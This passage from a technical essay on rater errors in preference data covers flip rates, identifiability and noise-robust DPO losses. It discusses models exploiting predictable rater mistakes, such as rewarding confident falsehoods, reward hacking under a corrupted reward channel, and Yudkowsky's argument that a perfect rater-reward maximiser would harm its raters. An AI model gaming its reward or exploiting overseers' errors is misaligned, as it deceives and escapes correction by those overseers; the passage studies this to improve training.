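The proof in their appendix sets three conditions. The score must change sign when the answers swap places, as any difference between two scores does. The two flip rates must be constant across comparisons, and both must be below one half. But the running example can satisfy all three. Suppose a dataset consists of comparisons like the one between A and B, and the developer always lists the true answer first. Then π is 0.75, ε₁ is 0.40 and ε₂ is 0.05, so the average flip rate is 31.25%. Uniform noise at that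 rate would leave A with 59% of the votes, but A has 46%. Rearranging the file after the votes are collected doesn't change which answers people chose.

The averaged rate is correct for the dataset as a whole, but on this pair raters still flip 40% of the time against A and 5% of the time against B. A symmetric loss is only guaranteed to rank two answers correctly if the averaged rate applies to that pair in both directions, and the three conditions don't ensure this. Shuffling the answers *before* raters see them ensures it for position habits, because A then appears on the favoured side half the time. The lemma and the shuffle together therefore solve the problem for a rater who likes the left-hand answer, but they don't help with a rater who likes confident answers, because an answer is just as confident on either side.

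Nishimori and colleagues illustrate asymmetric noise with an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's outputs to those of an older model, whatever their quality. They write this as a flip rate of 0 when GPT-4's answer is better and 1 when the older model's is, and a rate of 1 is outside the range the proof allows. If GPT-4's answer is better in 80% of the comparisons, the average flip rate is 20%, but the annotator is wrong every time the older model's answer is better. Because every label favours GPT-4, a model trained on these labels could not learn when the older model did better, whatever the loss function.

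They acknowledge that their analysis assumes instance-independent noise and that real preference data often breaks this assumption. Their example is that raters confuse similar answers more often than distinct ones. This is again an effect of difficulty, and it doesn't change which answer the majority prefers if the errors are equally likely in both directions. They reversed randomly chosen labels in their experiments, so their good results don't test directional errors either.

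### Tone as an addition to the score

A trainer can also write a directional error into the Bradley–Terry model itself, by treating the persuasive feature as if it added to an answer's score. If c(y) measures how confident an answer sounds and b is the pull of confidence on raters, then

P(y₁ over y₂) = σ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) + b·(c(y₁) − c(y₂)) )

In the running example, A's 75% support after checking corresponds to a score gap of 1.10 in A's favour, and its recorded support of 46.25% corresponds to a gap of 0.15 in B's favour. B's tone therefore shifts the gap by 1.25 points. With the penalty β at 0.1, training on checked preferences would multiply the odds of A against B by about 59,000, whereas training on the recorded choices multiplies the odds of B against A by about 4.5.

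*ABC-Align* (2026) uses this additive form to simulate a biased rater. The true reward is a weighted sum of 20 features, and the biased rater's reward has extra weight along a randomly chosen direction. Increasing the extra weight raises the share of labels that disagree with the true reward. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk likewise measure the effect of strain on raters as a shift in the fitted score difference. They expect a reward model to learn the shift by rewarding the wording that strained raters favour.

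Flip rates and added scores are not interchangeable. Both versions here match the running example at 75%, and the table shows what each predicts when informed support for A is lower or higher.

| Informed raters who prefer A | Recorded share for A with flip rates of 40% and 5% | Recorded share for A with 1.25 points for B's tone |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 38% | 30% |
| 75% | 46% | 46% |
| 90% | 55% | 72% |
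| 99% | 59% | 97% |

The predictions differ most where informed raters nearly agree. With an added score, a large enough difference in quality outweighs the effect of tone. With fixed flip rates, 40% of the raters who would favor A if they knew the facts choose B instead, no matter how strongly informed raters would agree. Which version fits better probably depends on what raters can see for themselves. Someone who notices some of B's faults but is partly swayed by its tone behaves roughly as the added score predicts. Someone who knows nothing about contract law can't tell how strongly lawyers would agree, so fixed flip rates seem the better description. An audit could settle which version fits better by measuring flip rates separately for close and lopsided questions. The recorded choices can't determine how large b is. As *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026)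 shows, comparisons alone don't identify the split between quality and bias.

### Whether to call it noise

The word "noise" suggests errors that a large dataset will average out, and neural networks do learn well from badly labelled data. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. Their best network still classified more than 90% of clean test images correctly.

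Counting the labels helps explain the result. A random label is correct one time in ten, so an image with one correct label and 100 random ones has on average 11 correct labels, against 10 for each wrong digit. The wrong labels roughly cancel out, leaving a small surplus of correct ones. Training with more noise requires more data. With 10 random labels for each correct one, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy, and with 50 it needed about 10,000.

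In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022), Priebe, Huang and colleagues later proved that, with enough data, certain networks reach the best possible accuracy without correction if the noise is symmetric and its rate is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. For a choice between two answers, that limit is one half. Reward models also tolerate random labels well. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 0.804 on the benchmark RewardBench when trained with 25% random labels, 0.722 with 75%, and 0.532, close to chance, when all the labels were random. It was also robust to systematic calibration errors, but a rater who misuses a rating scale makes a different kind of error from one who is drawn to one kind of answer.

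Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that raters' mistakes can do far more harm than the small loss of accuracy this evidence might suggest. In item 20 of *AGI Ruin* (the "List of Lethalities"), his list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, he writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best predictor of their choices must therefore also predict their errors, and will give high scores to whatever causes those errors. He concludes that an AI which perfectly learned and perfectly maximised raters' rewards would kill the raters.

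The robustness results stop applying under majority reversal, when errors make a wrong label more common than the correct one. Rolnick and colleagues also tried making some wrong digits more common than others, and accuracy held up as long as the correct label was the most common, even by a small margin. In the running example, the wrong answer, B, is chosen more often than A, and more data makes B more likely to lead. B leads in about three out of four samples of 100 recorded choices, and in 99 out of 100 samples of 1,000. Priebe and colleagues' proof covers only symmetric noise, so it doesn't contradict Yudkowsky's premise, which concerns a different kind of error.

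The optimists are right that enough data will reveal the correct order if the answer informed raters prefer keeps its majority in the recorded choices. But errors can still shrink the score gap between the answers. If 90% of informed raters prefer A, the flip rates in the example leave A with 54.5% of the recorded choices, and the gap falls from 2.20 to 0.18.

Yudkowsky is also right that predictability matters. In Rolnick and colleagues' experiments, the noise could depend on the digit but not on the particular image, so nothing about an image could help a network predict that its label was wrong. A reward model can, however, learn to favor a confident tone from the text. Suppose a true answer should score 1 higher than a false one, but each step up in confidence adds 0.5 to an answer's score. If the answers in the training comparisons never differ by more than one step, the true answer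 wins at least 62% of the time and the data contains no majority reversal. Reinforcement learning may then produce a false answer that is three steps more confident than the true one. If the reward model extrapolates linearly, the false answer scores 0.5 higher. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* also predicts that reinforcement learning will amplify errors in the reward model.

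None of this establishes Yudkowsky's conclusion, which depends on perfect learning and perfect maximisation. Real reward models learn raters' habits imperfectly, and the KL penalty limits how much the language model can exploit them. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* gives eight team members' views on his list, including comments on item 20 from two members, neither of whom denied that raters err systematically. One mostly agreed with the item but called it misleading, since a major hope is to make the oversight process smarter than the model it oversees. The other accepted the statement as worded and was unsure whether people could build enough self-correction into the most important parts of human feedback.

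The regularity of these errors also helps a trainer correct for them. A trainer who knows the direction and size of raters' bias towards a confident tone can subtract it, whereas nobody can predict which comparison a slip of the mouse will spoil. Calling mistaken preferences noise is reasonable if the model allows different flip rates in each direction, but misleading if it leads a trainer to expect the errors to cancel.

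## Testing whether comparisons alone can separate error from value

When raters keep choosing confident answers, the tone may be misleading them, or they may simply like it. These explanations call for different training, but a developer can't tell which is right from ordinary comparisons, however many they collect. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would determine it, given the model's assumptions, and the part of a preference that comes from error is not identifiable from comparisons alone. Several results going back to 2017 help show what else a trainer would need to know.

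### Two worlds with the same votes

Suppose that answers differ only in whether they are true and whether they sound confident, and that each property adds a fixed amount to an answer's score. In the taste world, people who know the facts value truth at 1.10 points on the Bradley–Terry scale and a confident tone at 1.25, and raters make no mistakes. In the error world, people who know the facts value truth at 1.10 and tone at zero, but ordinary raters choose as if a confident tone were worth 1.25.

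Answer A in the running example is true but hedged, and answer B is false but confident. In the taste world A scores 1.10 and B scores 1.25. In the error world A scores 1.10 and B scores 0, but the raters' error adds 1.25 to B. Either way, A's share of the recorded choices is

σ(1.10 − 1.25) = σ(−0.15) ≈ 46%

The worlds also match on every other comparison, because a recorded choice depends only on the sum of value and error. They differ in what raters would choose after checking the facts.

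| First answer against second | Recorded share for the first, both worlds | Informed share, taste world | Informed share, error world |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and hedged, false and confident | 46% | 46% | 75% |
| True and hedged, false and hedged | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| True and confident, false and confident | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| True and confident, true and hedged | 78% | 78% | 50% |
| False and confident, false and hedged | 78% | 78% | 50% |
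| True and confident, false and hedged | 91% | 91% | 75% |

Correct training would therefore favour B over A in the taste world and A over B in the error world. Leaving the data alone gives the right result in the taste world and a badly wrong one in the error world, while subtracting 1.25 from confident answers does the reverse. The convergence theorem in *When Human Preferences Flip* doesn't help here, because training on the same data gives the same result whichever world produced it.

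In intermediate cases, informed people value tone at v and error supplies the remaining 1.25 − v. Informed raters prefer A whenever v is below 1.10, so A is the better answer if error accounts for more than 0.15 of the 1.25, or 12%. A trainer who is sure that at least an eighth of tone's effect is a mistake therefore knows that A is better, but not by how much. That seems a modest assumption about raters for factual questions, but comparisons can't confirm it.

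Describing the errors as flip rates doesn't remove the ambiguity. A recorded share of 46.25% fits 75% informed support with flip rates of 40% and 5%, and it also fits 46.25% informed support with no flips. Both cases satisfy the usual requirement that the two flip rates add up to less than one.

### A flat likelihood and two ways around it

Xu and colleagues studied the same ambiguity in language models that judge other models' answers. In their model, the probability that the judge prefers answer a, shown first, to answer b is

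σ(θ_a − θ_b + c·(x_a − x_b) + κ)

where θ is an answer's quality, x records whether it has some feature such as extra elaboration, c is the judge's bias towards that feature, and κ is a preference for whichever answer comes first. Now add δ·x to every answer's quality and subtract δ from c. The formula gives the same probability for every pair, whatever δ is. The taste world and the error world are one such step apart, with δ = 1.25. Comparisons therefore fix only the sum θ + cx, apart from the usual constant. They do fix κ, because the judge can see the same two answers in both orders.

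Xu and colleagues test whether data contain any information about c by choosing a value for c, fitting everything else as well as possible, and recording how probable the data are. They then repeat this for other values to see whether any of them fits better. They measure the difference in nats, where 3 nats means that one value makes the data about 20 times as probable as another. Four open models judged 48 pools of answers that the team had assembled from true and false statements, with or without authoritative-sounding clauses that added no content. The difference was 0.0000 nats in all 48, although the largest pools had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest. The test is easy to run wrongly. If c changes while the quality scores stay fixed, the fit gets worse, which looks like evidence of a bias. Xu and colleagues made this mistake in an earlier version.

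Standard software will still print an estimate of c, because it adds a prior, an assumption about which values are likely before seeing data. With the usual priors the estimate is

ĉ = λN·Cov(φ, x) / (λN·Var(x) + 1/τ²)

Here φ is the sum θ + cx, N is the number of answers, and λ and 1/τ² set the strength of the priors on quality and bias. The formula assigns to bias whatever part of the apparent quality varies with the feature. If the four kinds of answer are equally common and N is large, it gives a bias of 1.25 in both worlds, even though the true bias in the taste world is zero.

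The estimate is also wrong in the error world if confident answers tend to be true. If 80% of confident answers are true and 80% of hedged answers are false, the formula gives 1.91, but 0.66 of that is the value of truth. After the correction, a true confident answer beats a false hedged one by 0.44 instead of 1.10, or with 61% support instead of 75%.

Xu and colleagues measured the practical effect as the share of the five best answers in a pool of 30 that each method found. Correcting for elaboration raised this share by 20 to 32 percentage points for five cheap judges that were biased but competent. For a simulated judge with no bias, it lowered the share from 0.86 to 0.79. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries where people's quality scores rise with length, the share fell from 0.52 to 0.43. In simulations, correction stopped helping once the correlation between quality and the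 feature being corrected for passed a level between 0.22 and 0.60. That level depended mainly on the size of the bias and the number of answers, so it can't serve as a general threshold. A trainer who doesn't know the answers' quality also can't calculate the correlation.

One of two proposed remedies is to write the same content twice, once tersely and once with elaboration, and give both versions the same quality score. When the judge compares them, quality cancels and the choice depends only on c and κ. This raised the evidence about c from zero to 10.8 nats with 8 pieces of content and to 172.7 nats with 40.

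This design assumes that the elaboration is worthless, because it gives both versions the same quality score, so Xu and colleagues are only partly right that it restores identification "rather than adding an assumption". The assumption held in their experiment, where quality meant the number of true statements minus the number of false ones and the extra clauses were empty by design. A developer who rewrote answer A in a confident tone and showed raters both versions would find 78% choosing the confident one in both the taste world and the error world. The experiment would isolate the effect of tone, which is hard to do with ordinary answers that differ in many ways at once, but it would not show how much of that effect was a mistake.

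Their other remedy is to collect a small set of trusted verdicts, called anchors, and apply the correction only if the corrected scores agree with the anchors at least as well as the uncorrected ones. They tested this rule on 60 pools, drawing 100 sets of anchors for each. With ten or more anchors, the rule never applied a correction where the feature was a legitimate sign of quality, although with only 60 pools the true failure rate could be as high as 6%. In pools where correction was useful, the rule with 40 anchors applied it only 59% of the time and found 76% of the top answers, compared with 85% for always correcting.

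### Worlds with opposite values

Everything so far concerns how much people value tone. Older results describe a more extreme ambiguity, where it is unclear even whether people want something or want to avoid it.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) considers an agent whose observed reward may be distorted by errors. Let R be the true reward in some situation, between 0 and 1, and let C be the function that turns it into the observed reward. The agent would also observe C(R) in a world where the true reward is 1 − R and the distortion first undoes the reversal and then applies C, but the situations that are best in one world are worst in the other. In the paper's example, a household robot gets full reward while standing in the shower. The shower may have short-circuited its reward sensor, or the shower reward may be correct and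 the reward for baking cakes corrupt. If any distortion is possible, every strategy has a worst-case loss at least half as large as that of the worst strategy available.

An agent can perform badly even when it is told that errors are rare. Everitt and colleagues construct environments where at most two situations have distorted rewards and high rewards are plentiful. With 100 situations that might be distorted, an agent can still lose 0.99 out of a possible 1 at every step in the long run, even if it tries to infer the true reward instead of simply maximizing the observed one. This happens because the agent can't tell which of its observations are accurate.

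The flip-rate formula has the same symmetry. If only 25% of informed raters prefer A, and raters flip 95% of the time when their checked preference is A and 60% of the time when it is B, then A's recorded share is

(1 − 0.95) × 0.25 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.4625

which is again the share in the running example. Requiring the two flip rates to add up to less than one rules out this reversed world. It doesn't rule out the taste world, where both rates are zero.

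Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a similar result for inferring what people want from what they do. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, so behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function. The proof assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observations can't help.

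Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior doesn't reliably separate error from value. If planner p and reward R explain the behavior, so do the opposite reward and a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. The reversed description takes only a few more lines of code, so simplicity hardly distinguishes the two. Another of the simplest explanations is that the person is perfectly rational and wants exactly what they choose, which in preference data is the taste world. A trainer who always took the simplest explanation would conclude that raters never err, whether or not they do. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that these degenerate explanations are close to the simplest possible, given a reasonable programming language. They argue, but don't prove, that the explanation a sensible person would accept is more complex.

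One could object that nobody seriously thinks raters work against their own aims. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people judge one another's aims and mistakes all the time, and often agree. They infer that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable way to pursue it. These assumptions give good reason to reject the reversed world. They help less in choosing between the taste world and the error world, because many people like clear, confident answers and many are also too easily persuaded by them.

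In their example, Alice is playing poker with Bob, holds a strong hand, and calls his bet. She may want to win his money and judge from the cards that she probably will. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confident play that he has the better hand. She makes the same call in either case. An observer could look for the reason by inspecting how she reached the decision, if the observer can tell what each step means. Another option is to watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards, although interpreting that also takes some assumptions about Alice.

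Raters who have checked the facts would choose A 46% of the time in the taste world and 75% of the time in the error world. Fifty independent choices by such raters would distinguish the two worlds about 98% of the time, whereas a million ordinary choices would not help. This test assumes that the choice people make when they know the facts is the one that counts, a normative assumption already built into the definition of a mistaken preference. A model of what raters believe could also distinguish the worlds, if evidence other than their choices supported it.

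### Knowing where raters err, but not which way

*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) studies feedback that is biased on only some prompts. According to the current abstract, a learner needs exponentially many samples to work out the true reward, but only a modest number if it can identify where feedback is unreliable. This would mean that a trainer needs to know only *where* raters err. The proof in the September 2025 version doesn't support this conclusion.

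In that version, a fraction α of prompts belongs to a hidden subset. There are two possible worlds, plus and minus, with opposite rewards on the subset. Raters pick the better answer there with probability ½ + ε in the plus world and ½ − ε in the minus world, so if ε is 0.1, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. On all other prompts they choose at random.

| | Plus world | Minus world |
|---|---|---|
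| Better answer | A | B |
| Probability that a rater picks the better answer | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Probability that a rater picks A | 0.6 | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 |

In general, the probability of picking A is ½ + ε in the plus world and 1 − (½ − ε) = ½ + ε in the minus world. Switching worlds reverses both the reward and the bias, so the choices look the same, as in the proof by Everitt and colleagues.

The mistake is in the step that measures how much each comparison reveals. Gaikwad computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and gets

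κ(ε) = 4ε·atanh(2ε) ≈ 0.081 nats per comparison

These are the probabilities of choosing the *better* answer, but the learner sees only which answer the rater chose. That choice has probability 0.6 in both worlds, so the divergence is zero.

Of the paper's two main results, the lower bound still holds here but is much too weak, and the upper bound fails. The lower bound on expected loss after n queries is (γ/4)·e^(−nακ), where γ is the value at stake, but a learner with no information can't get its worst-case loss below γ/2 however large n is. The upper bound relies on a flag that marks the prompts in the subset and a majority vote on the flagged ones. That vote comes out 60 to 40 for A in both worlds, so more votes make the estimate of 60% more precise without helping the learner tell the worlds apart.

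Even if accepted as stated, the formulas don't show an exponential barrier. The lower bound on the loss shrinks exponentially as queries are added, so the minimum number of queries grows only logarithmically as the target loss shrinks. With α at 5% and ε at 0.1, cutting the loss to a tenth of γ would take at least 226 queries by the lower bound and about 2,300 by the method with the flag. The September version notes that the two bounds depend on α and ε in the same way.

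The argument does work if the learner knows which way the error goes. If it knows that raters are wrong more often than right on the flagged prompts, a 60% vote for A identifies B as the better answer, and about 115 flagged comparisons would bring the expected loss down to a tenth of γ. Gaikwad suggests building flags from disagreement between two preference models, which might locate unusual prompts but wouldn't show which answer was better. Gaikwad also suggests estimating the size of the bias from adjudicated comparisons, which would reveal its direction as well.

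Knowing the direction of the errors helps less for a feature such as tone than it does in this construction. Even if a trainer knows that errors favour confident answers and that people don't actually dislike confidence, informed support for A could be anywhere between 46% and 75%. That range still includes both the taste world and the error world.

### Repeated ratings of the same comparison

Research on label noise is more hopeful because repeated labels can sometimes reveal flip rates without any clean labels. In *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2023) study when this is possible if the rates vary from one example to the next. A transition matrix lists the probability that each clean label is recorded as each possible label. Building on a theorem by Kruskal, the paper shows that one noisy label per example isn't enough in the general case. *InstanT*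 (2023) reproduces the argument for two classes, where two labels per example leave the rates undetermined and three are sufficient.

Counting equations shows why. Take many comparisons between a hedged answer and a confident one, each with a correct choice on which all informed raters would agree. Let p be the fraction in which the hedged answer is correct. Let ε_A be the flip rate in those cases and ε_B the flip rate in the others. If raters err independently of one another, then

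P(one rater picks hedged) = p(1 − ε_A) + (1 − p)ε_B

P(two both pick hedged) = p(1 − ε_A)² + (1 − p)ε_B²

P(three all pick hedged) = p(1 − ε_A)³ + (1 − p)ε_B³

There are three unknowns, so three ratings give enough equations to solve for them without knowing the correct answer to any comparison, while one or two ratings give too few. The equations also have a second solution with the two classes swapped, but requiring the flip rates to add up to less than one rules it out.

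The weak point is the assumption that raters' errors are independent, because raters often believe the same myth or are swayed by the same tone. The next table compares independent errors with errors that all raters make on the same comparisons, using flip rates of 40% and 5%.

| Situation | One picks hedged | Two both do | Three all do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged answer correct in 75%, independent errors | 46% | 27% | 16% |
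| Hedged answer correct in 75%, shared errors | 46% | 46% | 46% |
| Hedged answer correct in 46%, no errors | 46% | 46% | 46% |

With independent errors, the falling percentages let a trainer solve for 75%, 40% and 5%. With shared errors, the ratings are identical to those of raters who never make mistakes, so the equations return flip rates of zero and the method would classify the worst data as error-free.

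The equations also need a checked preference that all three raters share, and differences in taste mean there isn't one. In the running example, 75 of 100 informed raters prefer A and the other 25 don't. The raters' votes on A and B are independent, so the chance that two both choose A is 0.4625², and a third rater adds no information. Asking one person three times would supply a common checked preference, but it wouldn't detect a sincere mistake.

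The ratings can be of different kinds. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) proves a version for examples with several labels, such as images tagged with more than one object. Two of the other labels can replace repeated ratings of one label if all three are independent given that label's true value. For factual answers, a trainer might combine a rater's choice with an automated search and a check by a different model. This could work if the three fail for different reasons, but a search engine that returns a popular myth fails for much the same reason as a rater who believes it.

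Liu and colleagues also discuss assumptions that earlier methods used in place of repeated labels. Some methods rely on anchor points, which are examples whose clean label is practically certain. Others assume that similar examples have the same clean label, so a neighbour's label can count as an extra label. The neighbour assumption is risky for preference data because comparisons can be similar partly in how they mislead raters, as when each sets a hedged truth against a confident falsehood.

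### If the model of the rater is slightly wrong

Even if a trainer learns something about raters' errors from outside the comparisons, that knowledge will be approximate, and a small mistake in it might ruin the result. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives reasons for both worry and hope.

The worrying theorem concerns tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any dataset and any assumed model of the human, there is a possible human who behaves almost the same as the model but whose true reward is very different from the one the trainer infers. The squared error in the inferred reward is more than half its largest possible value. However, the proof makes the human's behaviour differ from the model's at exactly the actions in the dataset, which Hong and colleagues think is unlikely in practice.

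The encouraging theorem assumes that the probability of each choice is strongly log-concave in the reward. Roughly, this means that once an action has become less attractive as some part of the reward increases, further increases can't make it attractive again. The expected squared error in the inferred reward is then at most 2/m times the average divergence between the real human and the human model, where m measures how strongly the condition holds. In experiments with simulated tasks and real human demonstrations, small errors in the human model also led to small errors in the inferred reward.

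In the running example, then, the correction for tone can be useful without being exact. If a trainer subtracts 1.00 from confident answers when the true error is 1.25, A's lead is 0.85 instead of 1.10. That puts informed support at 70%, close to the correct 75%.

Hong and colleagues set aside the two-worlds problem by assuming that the correct model of the human would identify a unique reward. Their divergence also can't be calculated from comparisons, because it measures how well the assumed model predicts choices *given the true reward*. In the error world, a trainer who assumes that raters make no mistakes would predict from the true reward that raters choose A 75% of the time, when they actually choose it 46% of the time. The divergence on that comparison is large, at 0.19 nats. But the trainer has to estimate the reward from the data, and with that estimate the model predicts exactly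 46% and appears to have no error. A better model of the rater does improve the inferred reward, but a closer fit to the comparisons doesn't show that the model is better.

### Assumptions that are strong enough

Everitt and colleagues also show that their agent can learn the true reward of a situation if it can observe that reward from somewhere it knows to be safe from distortion. Otherwise it needs more than 2q separate observations, where q is the largest number that could be wrong. With at most two wrong out of five, for example, the majority must be right. They say that assuming such a limit suits faulty sensors, and that human misjudgements probably call for a different assumption. For raters, assuming that at most two in five are wrong means assuming that majority reversal never happens.

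A safe region, meaning a subject where raters make no mistakes, is a more promising idea for preference data. Suppose raters know the facts about cooking but not about contract law, and a confident tone adds 0.20 to an answer's score in cooking and 1.25 in law. If cooking is a safe region, 0.20 is how much people really value a confident tone there. If they value it equally in law, the other 1.05 is error, and A's informed support on a legal question would be 71%. But they may value it more in law, since a worried client could reasonably want a lawyer's answer to be clearer than a recipe.

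Audited answers avoid that difficulty because they supply checked preferences for the kind of question at issue. Xu and colleagues used LLMBar, a benchmark of answer pairs with human-checked verdicts, in which the worse answer is sometimes superficially attractive. They used the verdicts to fit a correction for length and formatting. On one group of misleading pairs, the correction raised a model judge's agreement with the verdicts from 58% to 86%. It left agreement almost unchanged on ordinary pairs, where longer answers were often better.

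| Assumption | What it makes identifiable | Does it require knowing the truth? |
|---|---|---|
| A feature is worthless | The size of the error it causes, from versions of the same content with and without it | Not for individual answers, but the trainer must know that informed people wouldn't value the feature |
| Raters are reliable in one region | What people value there, and the size of errors elsewhere if people's values are the same | The trainer must know where raters have the facts |
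| The direction of the error is known | The better answer, if raters are known to be wrong more often than right; only a range, if they are known to lean towards a feature | Usually for enough past cases to establish the direction |
| Raters err independently, and their flip rates add up to less than one | Both flip rates, from three ratings of each comparison on which informed raters would agree | No, but the trainer must rule out shared false beliefs |
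| Some answers have been audited | Flip rates in each direction, for the kinds of comparison in the audited set | Yes, for every audited comparison |

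## Corrective losses with one error rate for all comparisons

The simplest way to use a flip rate is to assume it is the same for every comparison and build it into the training loss. The trainer then needs only one number instead of an audit of each feature. These methods don't try to find the wrong labels, which is hard to do from single choices. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, consider a trainer who knows the true score gap d between two answers, assumes beforehand a 50% chance of a flip, and has to guess from one label whether it was flipped. The best guess is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|). For answers A and B in the running example, where d is 1.10, that is one time in four.

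A uniform correction can help when errors are equally common in both directions. When they favour confident answers, it makes the running example worse.

### Three ways to change the loss

Let z be the model's score gap in favour of the answer the rater chose. The ordinary loss is ℓ(z) = −log σ(z). If the rater had chosen the other answer, the loss would have been ℓ(−z), which equals ℓ(z) + z.

Label smoothing treats each choice as slightly uncertain. Chowdhury and colleagues credit its use in DPO to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, who called the method conservative DPO, or cDPO. Its loss is

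(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + εz

With ε at 0.1, the loss on a single comparison is lowest when the model gives the chosen answer a 90% chance of winning, which is a reward gap of 2.2, so the model never becomes certain about any one label. But smoothing doesn't undo noise. If a share q of raters choose an answer, the model learns a share of ε + (1 − 2ε)q, which is the formula for *adding* flips at rate ε. For example, if 75% of informed raters prefer an answer and 10% of choices flip, the recorded share is 70%, and cDPO learns 66%.

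Robust DPO, or rDPO, aims to make the average loss on noisy labels equal to the ordinary loss on clean ones. Call the new loss ℓ̃. A clean label survives with probability 1 − ε and flips with probability ε, so ℓ̃ has to satisfy two equations, one for each possible clean label:

(1 − ε)ℓ̃(z) + εℓ̃(−z) = ℓ(z)

(1 − ε)ℓ̃(−z) + εℓ̃(z) = ℓ(−z)

Multiplying the first by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, removes ℓ̃(−z). The factor left on ℓ̃(z) is (1 − ε)² − ε², which equals 1 − 2ε, so

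ℓ̃(z) = [(1 − ε)ℓ(z) − εℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2ε) = ℓ(z) − εz/(1 − 2ε)

This is the rDPO loss of Chowdhury and colleagues. With the correct ε and enough data, the model learns (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which turns the recorded 70% back into 75%.

The method comes from Natarajan and colleagues, who derived it in 2013 for ordinary classification and allowed a different flip rate for each class. In the notation of the running example, with z now the score of A minus the score of B, their losses are

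if the rater chose A: [(1 − ε_B)ℓ(z) − ε_A ℓ(−z)] / (1 − ε_A − ε_B)

if the rater chose B: [(1 − ε_A)ℓ(−z) − ε_B ℓ(z)] / (1 − ε_A − ε_B)

With flip rates of 40% and 5%, and 46.25% of raters choosing A, the corrected losses average to exactly 0.75·ℓ(z) + 0.25·ℓ(−z), the loss that informed raters would have produced. The original version therefore works for the running example, provided the trainer knows both rates and which answer is the hedged one. Chowdhury and colleagues kept only one rate. That is a natural simplification for a file of comparisons, where the two classes are just "first answer" and "second answer", but it discards the difference between the two flip rates, which the correction needs here.

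Unbiasedness has a price. For a given clean label, the rDPO loss takes one value if the label survives and another if it flips, and the two differ by z/(1 − 2ε). Its variance is therefore

ε(1 − ε)z² / (1 − 2ε)²

This is 0.14z² when ε is 0.1, 6z² when ε is 0.4 and about 25z² when ε is 0.45. As ε nears one half, the two kinds of label become almost equally common, and the method must magnify a shrinking difference between them. The variance stays bounded without the division by 1 − 2ε, as Chowdhury and colleagues point out, but the signal then shrinks by the same factor. They estimate that rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as DPO needs with clean labels, or 25 times as many at a flip rate of 40%.

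Symmetric losses, the third approach, don't require the trainer to know ε. A loss is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals some constant K for every z. The logistic loss isn't, because the sum grows with the size of the gap. The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^z), is symmetric with K = 1. Nishimori and colleagues use it in their method, SymPO, along with the ramp loss, which is a straight line cut off at 0 and 1. If labels flip at rate ε, the average symmetric loss is

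(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + ε(K − ℓ(z)) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εK

Noise only rescales the loss and adds a constant, so the same scores minimise it as with clean labels, whatever ε is.

A symmetric loss can't recover how strongly people prefer an answer. With any majority, the sigmoid loss keeps falling as the reward gap between two answers widens, so training pushes the gap as far as it can whether the majority is 54% or 99%. Nishimori and colleagues prove that the ranking is right and that the trained model improves on the model it started from, which is a weaker result than recovering the reward.

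### When the model disagrees with the label

These losses behave very differently on a comparison whose label contradicts the model. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the gap towards the recorded choice when ε is 0.2. A negative figure means the loss pushes the gap away from that choice.

| Loss | Model strongly favours the rejected answer (z = −4) | Model is undecided (z = 0) | Model strongly favours the chosen answer (z = 4) |
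|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| cDPO | 0.78 | 0.30 | −0.18 |
| rDPO | 1.32 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Sigmoid | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

The first three rows differ only by a constant. cDPO subtracts ε from DPO's push, and rDPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε). rDPO therefore pushes harder than DPO toward each label's preference, even though it is designed for noisy labels. Chowdhury and colleagues accept that this moves the model further in the wrong direction when a label is wrong, and rely on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones. rDPO's push also never fades, so on a comparison with a single label its loss falls without limit as the gap grows. Only the other comparisons or some restriction on the model can stop this, and Chowdhury and colleagues' theory assumes such a restriction.

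The sigmoid loss gives almost no weight to labels that strongly contradict the model's own preferences. *ROPO* (2024) uses a related loss, which Nishimori and colleagues describe as a weighted mixture of the logistic and sigmoid losses. Giving these labels little weight works well if the model is right and the rater made a mistake. But if the model has already learned to favour confident falsehoods, the labels that lose weight will include those from raters who correctly chose a true but hedged answer.

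A recent method falls on the same side. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, propose UDPO, whose loss is

−log[(e^z + a)/(e^z + 1)], with a = ε/(1 − ε)

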